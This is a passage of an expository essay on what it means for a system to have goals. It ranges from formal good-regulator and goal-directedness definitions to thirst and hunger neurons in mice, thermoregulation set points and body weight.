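The beliefs must also change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knew that the room was between 19 and 24 °C, and that the heating was on, would expect it to be between 20 and 25 °C ten minutes later. If the sensor then read 24 °C or more, they would conclude that the room was at 24 or 25 °C. The thermostat goes idle, and the observer attributes to it the belief that the room is between 20 and 25 °C. This belief is vaguer than the person's conclusion but consistent with it. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget information in this way.

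By the theorem, an agent is a good regulator, with a given good set and regulating set, if and only if the interpretation meets three conditions: the beliefs update consistently, at least one state has a belief that could be true of some environment, and every belief implies that the goal is met. The thermostat meets these conditions, since both ranges of belief lie within 19 to 25 °C.

The model may be trivial, however. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state. If the door stays where people want it, the theorem allows an observer to attribute a belief to the doorstop, but that belief never changes. A detective who eliminates one suspect after another is at the other extreme, because the beliefs an observer attributes to her change with what she finds out. The thermostat is much closer to the doorstop, since its two beliefs differ by only a degree at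 each end.

The observer also supplies the good set. Someone else could choose 15 to 30 °C, and the same thermostat would be a good regulator by that standard too. If the good set is temperatures below 10 °C, a broken thermostat that never starts heating is a good regulator in a house that cools to 5 °C and stays there. Observers can have good reasons for their choice, such as a designer's specification or a biologist's hypothesis about evolution, but those reasons come from outside the theorem. So would the evidence from Powers's test by disturbance, which would reveal that the first thermostat changes state at 20 and 24 °C.

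Successful regulation therefore does not show that an agent represents a gap. In the example, 19 °C and 22 °C are equally good, and no state of the thermostat varies with the distance from 22 °C or from any other best temperature. The attributed beliefs only place the room's temperature within a range and do not include such a distance.

### When every behaviour has a goal

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, let an observer imagine an environment in which some event counts as success. The observer may treat a system as pursuing that event if no other behaviour would make it more likely. They prove that every system has at least one such interpretation. A trivial one always exists because the observer can imagine an environment in which success is certain whatever the system does.

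In this framework the system receives no signal when it succeeds. Similarly, a castaway who throws messages into the sea may never learn whether anyone has read one. McGregor and colleagues show that the observer can always attribute to the system beliefs that update as if it had not yet succeeded, even if it has. This makes sense for the castaway, because her next message matters only if nobody has read the earlier ones. She can pursue her goal without being able to detect whether she has reached it.

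Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI safety, made a related point about *utility functions*, which assign a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. A robot that does nothing but twitch behaves optimally under a utility function that gives 1 to the exact history in which it twitches as it does and 0 to every other history. Such a function exists for any behaviour, so saying that an agent maximises some utility function is uninformative unless there are limits on which functions count.

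Researchers in this field have therefore looked for a narrower definition. They generally want it to restrict what can be a goal and to help predict behaviour. They also expect a more goal-directed system to adapt better to new circumstances and pursue its goal more efficiently, and many who work on AI risk also expect it to consider long-term effects. Detecting deviations is not one of these requirements, although a system that adapts to a change must presumably detect something about it.

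Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a formal measure that deals with the twitching robot. A *policy* is a complete rule for choosing actions. In her definition, a policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least *g* if there is a utility function *U* and a set of prior probabilities ζ about the world such that, for every policy π′,

if E_ζπ′[*U*] ≥ E_ζπ[*U*], then *K*(π′) ≥ *D*_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + *K*(*U*) + *g*.

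The first half picks out the policies whose expected utility is at least as high as that of π. The *K* of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, and *D*_KL measures how far ζ departs from ζ₀, a standard prior that favours simple worlds. Suppose the utility function takes 100 bits to describe and the prior departs from the standard one by 50 bits. If the shortest policy that does as well as π takes 400 bits, then π scores 400 − 100 − 50 = 250 for that goal, because a policy that does this well is much harder to specify than the goal itself.

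A utility function that rewards exactly the twitching robot's twitches has to specify them, so it is about as long as the robot's own program and leaves almost nothing for *g*. The measure has a different weakness, because *K* ignores how long a program takes to run. A program that searches every possible game of chess is short, although no computer could finish running it. A grandmaster would therefore score surprisingly low for the goal of winning at chess. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead adapts a technique for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Its measure can score an agent against one known utility function or a whole class of them. Kosoy's definition also leaves open how an agent produces its behaviour, so the agent doesn't have to compare the actual state with a target internally.

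### Goals as orderings

The theories so far mostly treat a goal as a state or a set of states to reach. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, instead define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of observations and actions. Of any two distributions, either one is better or they are equally good.

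Someone who only wants to get to the park has no reason to prefer one of six routes that lead there over another. If they also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass a café are better. Amir and colleagues call each class of equally good distributions a *telic state*, from the Greek word for an end. The ordering determines these classes, but not how much better one is than another or how far either is from the best.

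A distance returns when the agent learns. Suppose the walker's present habits take them past the café on half their walks, and they prefer a class of habits that would do so on 90%. The *telic distance* from their present habits to that class is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

and Amir and colleagues propose that learning works by reducing this number to zero. The comparison resembles the one in active inference between predicted and preferred outcomes. But it belongs to their account of learning, not to their definition of a goal. The walker could also improve by trying two routes and keeping the better one, which requires only the ordering.

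*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) makes a similar distinction for *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Abel and Ho compare rewards to the words and grammar of a language. Their meaning is the preference ordering over policies that the rewards produce, so two different sets of numbers can express the same goal.

For example, three policies might have values of 2, 5 and 9. Doubling these values and adding 20 gives 24, 30 and 38. The gap between the best and worst policies grows from 7 to 14, but the agent's preferences stay the same. The relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful if the ordering also covers gambles. With either set of values, the agent is indifferent between the middle policy and a gamble with a 3/7 chance of the best policy and a 4/7 chance of the worst. This indifference is still a fact about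 the agent's preferences, and the agent need not measure a gap to have it.

Abel and Ho describe a theorem showing that rewards which depend only on the current situation cannot express every division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Suppose a driver passes through two villages and may keep to the left in both or to the right in both, but must not switch. If each village has one reward for driving on the left and another for driving on the right, the two acceptable policies together earn as much as the two unacceptable ones. No choice of rewards can therefore make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones, even though the driver's goal is clear.

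An ordering also need not have a best element. A stamp collector may always prefer one more stamp, however many she has. She can rank any two collections and act to get the better one, although there is no ideal collection from which hers deviates.

Measuring progress can still be useful to an agent that has such an ordering. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and rewards herself whenever she improves on the previous day's time. If she loses nothing for getting slower, she can collect rewards forever by alternating slow and fast days. A matching penalty for each minute she loses removes this incentive. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that rewards and penalties that balance in this way leave the best policy unchanged, so she can use her daily progress as a guide without making it her goal.

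## Must a deviation occur before it is corrected?

Error-control and prediction accounts disagree about whether a deviation has to happen before an agent can deal with it. A torpedo, for example, steers by an error it has already made, but an animal that plans by active inference can look for food while its energy store is still full. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby argues that a regulator that acts only after an error has occurred can never be perfect.

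If somebody is about to put a cold flask into a water bath, the bath's thermostat gets no information about it until the water begins to cool. The human body regulates its red blood cells in much the same way. People who live at high altitude tend to develop more of these cells, as do people with certain heart diseases, but the lack of oxygen triggers the increase, not the thin air or the diseased heart as such. By contrast, a mouse that runs for its hole when a cat approaches is responding to the disturbance itself, and if it is quick enough, the cat's claws never touch it.

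A regulator driven only by error detects disturbances through the same variable that it is supposed to keep constant. The better it regulates, the less information that variable carries about them, and if the variable stayed perfectly constant, the regulator would have nothing to respond to. Suppose the heater has a gain of 9 and a target of 20 °C, and that on three mornings the unheated room would be at 5, 10 and 15 °C. By the feedback equation, the room settles at 18.5, 19 and 19.5 °C. It could not settle at the same temperature on any two of these mornings. If it did, the heater would add the same warmth on both, because it responds only to the room's temperature, and the room would then be colder on the colder morning. The heater reduces the 10-degree difference between the coldest and warmest mornings to 1 degree but cannot remove it.

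Ashby points out that error control, which corrects a deviation only after it has begun, is often good enough. A land animal passes through many degrees of dehydration before it dies of thirst, so a small loss of water can make it drink in time to prevent a fatal one. Error control is no use to a mouse avoiding a predator, because there are few stages between being safe and being caught.

The argument assumes that the heater's output depends only on the present temperature. A heater with integral control brings the room to exactly 20 °C in any constant weather, but it still responds to a change in the weather only after the room's temperature has changed. Ashby's conclusion therefore applies to how the room reaches its final temperature, even when that temperature is exactly 20 °C.

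### Measuring the cold directly

A controller with an outdoor sensor can avoid the error altogether. Let *d* again be the temperature of the unheated room, *r* the target, and *m* the controller's estimate of *d*, which it works out from the outdoor sensor. The controller adds *r* − *m* degrees of warmth, so the room's temperature is

*p* = *d* + (*r* − *m*).

If *d* is 5 °C and the estimate is correct, the controller adds 15 degrees and the room is at 20 °C. If a fault makes the estimate 7 °C, the controller adds only 13 degrees and the room settles at 18 °C, which is worse than the 18.5 °C that feedback alone would achieve. The controller cannot detect this error because it has no sensor in the room.

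Adding feedback with a gain of *K* gives

*p* = *d* + (*r* − *m*) + *K*(*r* − *p*)

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = *r* − (*m* − *d*)/(1 + *K*).

With a gain of 9, the faulty sensor now lowers the room temperature by only 0.2 °C, to 19.8 °C, because the feedback has to correct only the 2-degree mistake in the estimate rather than all 15 degrees of cold. The combination does better than feedback alone unless the estimate is wrong by 15 degrees or more. It also helps with disturbances that the outdoor sensor misses. If somebody opens a window and *d* drops from 5 to 3 °C while the estimate stays at 5, the room again settles at 19.8 °C.

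### Thirst that runs ahead of the blood

Animals seem to use a similar combination to control how much water they drink. The subfornical organ, a small region of the brain, senses the concentration, volume and pressure of the blood. Some of its neurons drive thirst, and stimulating them makes a mouse drink even if it has had plenty of water. Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues gave these neurons a protein that glows more brightly when they are active, and used an optical fibre in the brain to record their activity while mice ate and drank (*Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, 2016). Most of the recordings came from five mice.

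The neurons became very active in mice that had gone without water. When the mice got water back, the activity began to fall at the first lick, stopped falling whenever they paused, and returned to its normal level just as they stopped drinking. The fall was well under way within a minute, but blood samples still showed no change at five minutes. Silencing the neurons with a laser stopped thirsty mice from drinking, and they began to drink about two minutes after the laser was turned off. The drop in activity is therefore enough to explain why the mice stop drinking.

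An animal that kept drinking until its blood returned to normal would drink far too much. Suppose a mouse is short of 2 ml of water and drinks 0.2 ml a minute, and each sip takes 20 minutes to reach its blood. It has drunk enough after 10 minutes, but its blood does not return to normal until 20 minutes later. If it kept drinking until then, it would drink 6 ml, three times what it needed.

Zimmerman and colleagues also looked for the signal that quietens the neurons. Seeing water or licking an empty bottle had no effect. Cold metal in the mouth lowered the activity, and cold water lowered it more per lick than warm water. A cold sip restores no more fluid than a warm one, so the signal from the mouth can be a misleading marker. Salt water at first lowered the activity as fast as fresh water, but the activity rose again after about a minute. Later work by the same laboratory, reported in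 Neuroscience News' *Had Enough Water?*, identified a signal from the gut to the brain that depends on how concentrated the swallowed fluid is. Matsuda, Hiyama and colleagues (2020) found in *Distinct CCK-positive SFO neurons are involved in persistent or transient suppression* that different neurons in the subfornical organ are involved in lasting and brief reductions in drinking.

The thirsty mice had already deviated when they started to drink, so anticipation explains only why they stopped in time. Drinking during meals is a better example of action before any deviation, because food makes the blood more concentrated only later, as it is digested. When Zimmerman and colleagues gave fasted mice food without water, the thirst neurons became more active as soon as the mice began to eat, and their activity levelled off within 15 minutes. The blood was not yet more concentrated at that point,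 but it was after 45 minutes. Mice that had water with their food drank during the meal, and silencing the neurons greatly reduced this drinking without reducing how much they ate.

The same seems true of some responses that are not behaviour. Vasopressin is a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. *Predicting changes in osmolality* (Yang, Wang and Oka, 2021) describes two neural circuits that adjust its release when an animal eats or drinks, before the blood has detectably changed. Some anticipation does not require a measured disturbance, just as a heater on a timer does not need an outdoor sensor. According to *Circadian Rhythms of the Hypothalamus*, neurons in the brain's daily clock bring on thirst in advance by acting on another region that senses the blood.

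### Ending a meal in time

Eating involves a longer delay than drinking because the gut has to digest food and absorb its nutrients before the blood can carry them to the tissues. This commonly takes several hours. Hill and colleagues point out that an animal that ate until its tissues were well supplied would overeat grossly. Waiting for feedback would also be dangerous at the start of a meal, since an animal that could identify food only by eating it might poison itself.

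Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, used the same optical method to record a group of neurons that promote hunger. Fasting activates these neurons, and stimulating them makes a well-fed mouse eat voraciously. In ten mice that had fasted overnight, the signal fell by 37% within five minutes of a food pellet arriving. 96% of the change came before the first bite, although one might expect the neurons to quieten gradually as a meal took effect. A rubber stopper of about the same size had little effect, while peanut butter lowered the signal by 54%.

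The mice's energy stores had not changed, so the neurons' signal can't simply reflect how far those stores are below a target. Chen and colleagues propose that the neurons anticipate the effect of the meal, and that the drop in their signal stops the mouse from searching for food it has already found. When they took the food away after two minutes, the signal recovered, though much more slowly than it had fallen.

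If finding food quietens the hunger neurons, it is unclear why the mouse goes on to eat. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* offers part of an answer. Stimulating the neurons before food was available made mice eat more afterwards, so their activity has a lasting effect. The thirst neurons have no such lasting effect. Stimulating them for an hour before water was available did not increase later drinking, although mice licked about 500 times if they had water during the stimulation, compared with three times for controls.

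Beutler, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamics of Gut-Brain Communication Underlying Hunger*, found that the sight and smell of food are not enough to keep the activity of the hunger neurons low. Caged chocolate that the mice could not reach lowered the neurons' signal by 20% after five minutes but by only 7% after 20 minutes. When the mice could eat the chocolate, the signal was still down by about 25% after 20 minutes. Beutler and colleagues then pumped liquid food straight into the stomach, bypassing the senses. The signal began to fall within five minutes, and it fell in proportion to the number of calories. Sugar, fat and protein had similar effects, calorie for calorie, and fat and protein worked without raising blood sugar. A calorie-free sweetener had no effect on the signal. Water had no effect either, so the stretching of the stomach, which Hill and colleagues give as a marker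 for the end of a meal, must act in some other way.

The response to calories in the gut closely resembles the feedforward control of a boiler, which measures the steam going out before the water level changes. The response to the sight of food is harder to interpret. Mice whose signal fell more when food appeared ate more in the next 20 minutes, and the size of the fall accounted for 36% of the variation in how much they ate. Beutler and colleagues take this as evidence that the fall encodes a prediction of the coming meal. But some of these mice had already received calories through the tube, which would make them less responsive to food and less inclined to eat it. Hunger would also produce this correlation if it merely strengthened an automatic response to food.

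Both optical studies recorded the average activity of many neurons. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* describes recordings from single neurons. Their activity changed slowly, probably following the body's energy balance, and also changed within minutes or seconds in response to food cues and feeding. So the same kinds of neuron seem to carry both feedback and anticipation, and their activity at any one moment need not match the animal's current shortfall.

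### Is cold skin already a deviation?

Ashby also says that shivering can start when the body cools or, earlier, at the sight of something that will bring cold. The skin could give a similar warning, since it usually cools before the body's core. Kanosue, Crawshaw and colleagues (2010), in *Concepts to utilize in describing thermoregulation and neurophysiological evidence*, argue that the thermoregulatory system's main task is to protect core temperature against changes in the surrounding temperature. They therefore want to treat the surrounding temperature as a feedforward input, and complain that physiologists have not adequately recognised it as one.

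*The thermoregulation system and how it works* (2018) instead classes signals from most of the skin as extra feedback, which speeds up the response and reduces the remaining error. Only signals from hairless skin about the temperature of objects count as feedforward, and they guide behaviour, such as letting go of something hot. According to the review, physiological responses use no feedforward signals, which would rule out Ashby's example of shivering at the sight of cold.

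Much of this disagreement depends on what the controlled variable is. For Kanosue and colleagues it is core temperature, but the review treats it as an average temperature for the whole body, weighted heavily towards the core. Suppose the core counts for nine-tenths of the average and the skin for one-tenth. Someone with a core at 37 °C and skin at 33 °C has an average temperature of 36.6 °C. If they step outside and their skin cools to 23 °C while their core stays the same, the average falls to 35.6 °C. Their nerves and muscles do the same thing under either definition, but by the review's definition their shivering corrects a deviation of one degree, whereas if the controlled variable is core temperature, the shivering is anticipatory because no deviation has occurred yet.

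This problem does not affect every example. The thirst during meals came before any change in blood concentration, and counting food in the mouth as a deviation in body fluid would be artificial. But a claim that an animal acted before a deviation can be no stronger than the evidence about which variable the animal controls.

### A driver who corrects nothing

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a case of control in which nothing goes wrong or even threatens to. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), he imagines a car coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction and never adjusts them. Frankfurt thinks the driver is still guiding the car, because he is prepared to intervene if necessary and could do so fairly effectively. If the driver were asleep, the car might follow the same path, but he would not be guiding it.

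Frankfurt was arguing against causal theories of action, on which a movement is an action if the agent's desires, beliefs or intentions cause it in the right way. In his example, gravity moves the car, and the driver's state of mind seems to contribute nothing. Alfred Mele replied in 1997 that the driver can be satisfied with the car's motion only if he has some desire or intention about it. A causal theorist can then say that this desire or intention is one of the causes of his coasting, since it could, for instance, be why he keeps his foot off the brake.

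Ezio Di Nucci argued in 2011 that Frankfurt's view of guidance conflicts with his best-known argument about moral responsibility. In that 1969 argument, someone decides to do something while a hidden manipulator waits, ready to force him to do it if he shows signs of deciding otherwise. He never does, so the manipulator never acts. Frankfurt concludes that the person is responsible for what he did, although he could not have done anything else. Now suppose a manipulator would freeze the driver's hands if he tried to steer. The driver cannot intervene, so on Frankfurt's account he is not guiding the car, even though the manipulator has done nothing to him. One could accept both views by separating responsibility from control. The driver may be responsible for letting the car roll on, but he would not be controlling it, because he could not steer if the road curved.

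An error-control theorist can accept Frankfurt's example. A thermostat also has nothing to correct on a mild day when the room stays at 20 °C without heating, and Powers's test has to disturb a variable because observing an undisturbed one gives little evidence of whether it is controlled. The example shows that control can occur without a deviation, but the controller must still be able to detect one. The driver has to watch the road, and something in him must change when the car begins to drift. If Mele is right, the driver also needs a standard for the car's motion, although any position within his lane might satisfy it.

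### Errors in the past

Defenders of error control can reasonably answer the evidence on anticipation by arguing that anticipation has to be calibrated. An outdoor sensor is useful only if the controller adds the right amount of heat for each reading, and something must have established that amount. On this view, earlier errors, made while the animal was learning or its ancestors were evolving, shaped the response that now prevents new ones.

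Experience improves some of these responses. In mice that Chen and colleagues tested, chocolate lowered the activity of hunger neurons the first time the mice encountered it, and by the fourth time the fall was more than twice as fast. Hill and colleagues distinguish inherited markers from learned ones, and note that learned markers let an animal adjust to changes within its lifetime. In a passage that *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* quotes, Ashby says that learning is an advantage when disturbances differ from one generation to the next but stay constant within each.

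The reply is strongest where conditions keep changing. A sensor that is accurate today may drift, and a controller with no feedback would then add the wrong amount of heat indefinitely. An agent that has to stay accurate under those conditions needs to detect its mistakes at some point. The mice that drank salt water could do so because the signal from the gut reversed the one from the mouth.

But the original claim was that an agent must deviate before it can act to put things right. The reply replaces this with the weaker claim that an ability to act early depends on earlier errors, which allows the agent to prevent a new deviation before it happens.

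The earlier errors need not be deviations from a target either. Suppose the owner of the faulty outdoor sensor leaves the heating off one night. The controller forecasts that the room will fall to 7 °C, but it falls to 5 °C. The owner can use this forecast error to correct the sensor by 2 degrees, although the room had no target temperature that night. An animal could likewise learn that a smell comes before food from its errors in predicting when food will arrive, whether or not it is short of energy at the time.

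An animal also cannot learn from an error that kills it. A mouse might learn to avoid cats from a narrow escape or from the behaviour of other mice, but if it runs from the first cat it ever sees, it probably does so because of natural selection, in which case the errors were made by earlier mice that died.

Selection can produce such a response without any animal detecting an error. Suppose half the mice in a population drink while they eat, and the other half wait until their blood is too concentrated. Each mouse inherits its parents' habit, and the late drinkers leave 10% fewer offspring. After 20 generations, late drinkers make up about 11% of the population. No mouse compared the two habits or changed its own. One could say that the population detects the disadvantage of drinking late, in the weak sense that its make-up changes reliably with that disadvantage. But that make-up is a property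 of the population, not of any single mouse.

A mouse that drinks early detects that it is eating. Because meals reliably make the blood more concentrated, it also detects a coming deviation in the weak sense. On Millikan's theory, its thirst might even mean that its body will soon be short of water, since that condition made early drinking useful to its ancestors. None of this requires the mouse to have made the error itself. If it always had water with its food, it could drink early enough at every meal that no meal ever made its blood too concentrated.

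## Does regulation need a stored target and a comparison?

A mouse that drinks with its meals keeps its blood near one concentration. Its brain might do this by storing a target value and comparing the blood's concentration with it. Physiologists have argued for decades over whether regulation works this way. Most of the argument has been about body temperature, the textbook example of a set point.

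In the 1960s James Hardy and others applied control theory to human body temperature. In the model that grew out of their work, sensors in many parts of the body send signals to a single controller in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. The controller combines the signals into one overall temperature, compares it with a stored reference of about 37 °C, and uses the difference to control effectors such as sweat glands, blood vessels in the skin and the muscles that shiver. Some neurons in the hypothalamus fire at the same rate whatever their temperature, and Hardy thought they might supply the reference. Imeri (2017), in *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system*, recalls teaching this model to medical students and finding it simple, clear and powerful.

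Romanovsky (2007), in *Thermoregulation*, argues that the brain doesn't have to calculate an overall body temperature or compare it with a set point. In his account, each effector has its own loop, which runs from sensors through the nervous system to the gland, vessel or muscle and responds to its own mix of skin and core temperatures. The loops work together because they all act on the same body, so when one warms the body, the others respond to the change.

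### A body with two thresholds

A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose a body produces an extra 200 W of heat for every degree its temperature is below 36.8 °C, and loses an extra 200 W for every degree above 37.2 °C. Between those thresholds it does neither. If cold surroundings start to draw off 100 W, the body cools to 36.3 °C, half a degree below the lower threshold, where it produces an extra 100 W. If exercise adds 100 W instead, the body settles at 37.7 °C. An observer who recorded its temperature through mild days and nights would find an average of about 37 °C, but no part of the body stores that number.

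The same arrangement can bring in the least demanding response first. Suppose the skin's blood vessels start to widen at 37.2 °C and remove 200 W per degree above that, up to a maximum of 60 W. Sweating, which uses water, starts at 37.4 °C and also removes 200 W per degree. A heat load of 30 W takes the body to 37.35 °C, below the point where sweating starts. A load of 100 W takes it to 37.6 °C, where the vessels remove 60 W and sweating removes 40 W. The two responses look coordinated, although neither loop receives a signal about what the other is doing.

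Mitchell, Fuller and colleagues, in *Revisiting concepts of thermal physiology* (2025), make the same point with a water tank. One float opens an inlet valve when the level drops, and another opens an outlet when it rises. If somebody pours water in steadily, the level rises until water flows out as fast as it comes in. The level then stays displaced, as it would under any proportional control. In a companion review with the same title, Mitchell, Maloney and colleagues (2025) find no evidence that any animal regulates its temperature by integral control, which could remove such a displacement.

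However, a single controller could produce the same displacement by storing 37 °C, subtracting it from the body's temperature and ignoring any difference smaller than 0.2 °C. With the same gain, the body would also settle at 36.3 °C in the cold and 37.7 °C in the heat, so the displacement is not evidence against a stored target. The two-threshold model shows that a body could regulate its temperature without storing 37 °C, but not that real bodies do so.

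A steady temperature is not evidence for a stored target. Mitchell and colleagues describe an insulated flask standing in a thermostat-controlled water bath. The water in the flask varies less in temperature than the water in the bath, although the thermostat senses only the bath. The core temperature of an Antarctic icefish varies less than that of large mammals because the sea around it stays at about the same cold temperature.

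### Fever

Fever provides the strongest case for a stored target. A marathon runner and a patient with an infection may both reach 39 °C, but the runner sweats as their temperature rises, while the patient shivers under a blanket. In the unified model, only the patient's set point has risen, and the runner cannot lose heat fast enough. Researchers have also used changes in the set point to explain the daily rise and fall of body temperature, the low but steady temperatures of hibernation, and menopausal hot flushes, in which women sweat before their temperature has changed.

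Thresholds can also explain fever if the infection raises them together. If both thresholds in the model rise by 2 degrees, to 38.8 and 39.2 °C, a body at 37 °C is 1.8 degrees below the lower one. It produces an extra 360 W of heat and warms until it reaches 38.8 °C. When the fever breaks and the thresholds drop back, the body is 1.6 degrees above the upper one and sheds an extra 320 W. The runner's thresholds have not moved, so if her muscles add 400 W, she settles at 39.2 °C, sweating hard.

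A shared chemical signal would be enough to make independent thresholds all rise at once. During an infection the brain makes prostaglandin E2, which acts on neurons in the preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus. Of the four known prostaglandin E2 receptors, only EP3 is necessary for the fever that bacterial molecules cause, according to *EP3 is the only prostaglandin E receptor required for lipopolysaccharide-induced fever*. Neurons with this receptor can also lower body temperature. *Prolonged activation of EP3 receptor-expressing preoptic neurons underlies torpor responses* (Machado, Raffin and colleagues, 2023) links their activation to torpor, a state in which an animal short of food lets its body cool to save energy.

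So the preoptic area seems to contain something like a dial, which is some evidence for the unified model. But a dial can change the temperature at which a system settles without storing that temperature. *Artificial homeostatic temperature regulation via bio-inspired feedback mechanisms* describes an electronic device in which artificial neurons control the temperature of a plate. Its designers can raise or lower the temperature at which the plate settles by changing how strongly the neurons inhibit one another. They did not enter that temperature anywhere, and they found it hard to predict because it depends on how the neurons, the plate and the surroundings interact.

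### Telling a stored target from a set of thresholds

If one stored target fixes both thresholds, changing it should move them by the same amount. An experimenter can therefore look for a condition that moves only one threshold. Romanovsky gives the example of endotoxin shock, a severe reaction to bacterial toxins. The brain temperature at which an animal starts to produce extra heat falls by about 2 °C, but the temperature at which the blood vessels in its tail widen falls by at most a few tenths of a degree. In the model, this would put the lower threshold at 34.8 °C and leave the upper one at about 37.2 °C. A cold load of 100 W would then lower body temperature to 34.3 °C, while a heat load of 100 W would still raise it to 37.7 °C. Some fevers also widen the gap between the thresholds, according to *The thermoregulation system and how it works*.

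Critics reply that an animal in shock has to keep its vessels narrow to maintain its blood pressure, so it may be unable to use them to regulate temperature. Romanovsky answers that the question is whether the thresholds can move independently, whatever the reason. That is fair, but a defender of the unified controller could still explain the thresholds with a single stored target. If that target dropped by 1 degree, to 36 °C, and the controller began to ignore differences of up to 1.2 degrees, the thresholds would again be 34.8 and 37.2 °C.

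Changing skin and core temperature separately is a stronger test of whether the brain calculates one overall temperature. If it does, and the core counts for nine-tenths of the total and the skin for one-tenth, then cooling the core by 0.5 °C while warming the skin by 4.5 °C would leave the total unchanged, and every effector should carry on as before. If each effector weights core and skin differently, some will respond. For instance, one that weights the skin at two-tenths will behave as though the body had warmed by 0.5 °C.

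Physiologists can do such experiments by *thermal clamping*, holding some parts of the body at a fixed temperature while varying others. Claus Jessen controlled the skin temperature of goats with a water spray and a bath, and used heat exchangers in their blood vessels to change the temperatures of the trunk and the brain independently. Mitchell and colleagues conclude from work on several species that the mix does differ between effectors. In humans, for example, skin temperature has more influence on behaviour, such as moving somewhere warmer, than on sweating.

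Recordings from nerves support this. In *Multiple thermoregulatory effectors with independent central controls*, McAllen, Tanaka and colleagues (2010) compared the nerve fibres supplying four effectors in anaesthetised rats: the blood vessels of the tail, the blood vessels of the back skin, heat-producing brown fat, and the muscles of the hind legs. Cooling the skin activated all four sets of fibres, but at quite different thresholds. The tail fibres were the most responsive to core temperature and the leg muscle fibres the least. McAllen and colleagues infer that each set has its own temperature sensors in the brain. They suggest this is to be expected if evolution added the effectors one at a time, since well-placed thresholds would have made further wiring between them unnecessary.

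The case against a single overall temperature is therefore strong, at least for the animals studied in this way. Each loop could still contain a small controller with its own stored target.

### Is a threshold a small set point?

Mitchell and colleagues want to reserve the term "set point" for the temperature at which each effector becomes active. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* (Marino, 2026) allows the same usage and describes whole-body temperature as a balance point that emerges from the effectors acting together. Romanovsky would drop "set point" because readers inevitably associate it with a central controller. These writers mostly agree about how the body works but disagree about which term is less misleading.

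The biologist Shigeo Kobayashi makes a more substantial claim, that the sensors themselves are comparators. He and his colleagues tested it on TRPM8, a protein in the cold-sensing nerves of the skin that lets charged particles into the cell. Tajino, Hosokawa and colleagues (2011), in *Cooling-Sensitive TRPM8 Is Thermostat of Skin Temperature against Cooling*, put the protein into cultured cells and slowly cooled them. Above an average of 28.4 °C it was inactive. Below that, its output *y* grew roughly in proportion to the shortfall:

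*y* = *k*(28.4 − *T*)

where *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant. At 22.4 °C the output is 6*k*. In a room at 10 °C, normal mice spent more time on the heated half of the floor than mice without TRPM8 did, so the protein does help to drive a correction.

An agent can have an error signal without a comparator. TRPM8, a protein that senses cold in the skin, responds only to the temperature, and its threshold of 28.4 °C comes from how the protein changes shape. Its output can still be an error signal, because it varies with how far the temperature is below 28.4 °C and drives a response that warms the skin. We can calculate that difference by subtracting the temperature from 28.4 °C, but the protein need not perform the subtraction, just as the float in a flush toilet controls the water level without subtracting it from a target.

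It is less clear that the protein regulates skin temperature. When Tajino and colleagues cooled the room from 27 to 10 °C, skin temperature fell from 34.2 to 24.1 °C in both kinds of mice, but the core stayed about 1 °C warmer in the normal mice. So without a heated floor to move to, the mice used the signal from their skin mainly to protect their core temperature. The signal can also be false, because TRPM8 responds to menthol as well as to cold. In a room at 27 °C, menthol on the skin of normal mice raised their core temperature by 1.3 °C, although nothing had cooled them.

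Kobayashi restated his view in 2015, and Werner replied sharply in *Temperature receptors in cutaneous nerve endings are not thermostat molecules*. Werner objects that the signals of many temperature-sensing proteins add up within a nerve and then mix with other signals in the brain, so the threshold of a single protein may have no counterpart in what the animal does. He also thinks Kobayashi found a thermostat because he was convinced there had to be one. The first objection shows that we can't infer an animal's target from the threshold of one of its sensors. It doesn't show that TRPM8 is unimportant, since mice without it behave differently.

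An animal's preferred temperature can depend on several parts of its body at once, as it does in fruit-fly larvae. Sensors near the surface of a larva's body detect warming and cooling over a wide range, but the larva seeks out one temperature within that range. In *Gain Control of Peripheral Input by Core Brain Thermosensors Drives Drosophila Thermoregulation*, Lazopulo, Zlatic and colleagues (2026) traced this preference to warmth-sensitive neurons in the brain. Above the preferred temperature, these neurons make the larva turn when it gets warmer. They keep responding only if they are warm themselves and also receive signals from the outer sensors. Lazopulo and colleagues conclude that brain temperature adjusts how much weight the outer signals have.

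If that weight were 0 at 22 °C and 1 at 26 °C (invented numbers), a one-degree rise would make a larva turn at 26 °C and have no effect at 22 °C. This mechanism multiplies one signal by another, and the larva does not need to subtract its temperature from a stored value, although Lazopulo and colleagues call the preferred temperature a set point.

### Body weight

The thresholds in the temperature model respond to temperature, but some variables may settle without any part of the body detecting them. An adult's weight often stays much the same for years, and one explanation is that the brain defends a set point for it. In *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation*, Keijer, Hoevenaars and colleagues (2014) object that nobody has found this set point, and that it fits badly with the worldwide rise in obesity. They prefer the idea of a *settling point*, a weight that results from a person's genes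 and circumstances with little active regulation.

Body weight could settle at a stable level without anything in the body measuring it, because heavier bodies use more energy. For example, suppose a person burns 1,000 kcal a day plus 20 for each kilogram of body weight. If they eat 2,400 kcal a day, they settle at 70 kg, where they burn as much as they eat. If cheaper food leads them to eat 2,600 kcal, they gain weight more and more slowly and settle at 80 kg.

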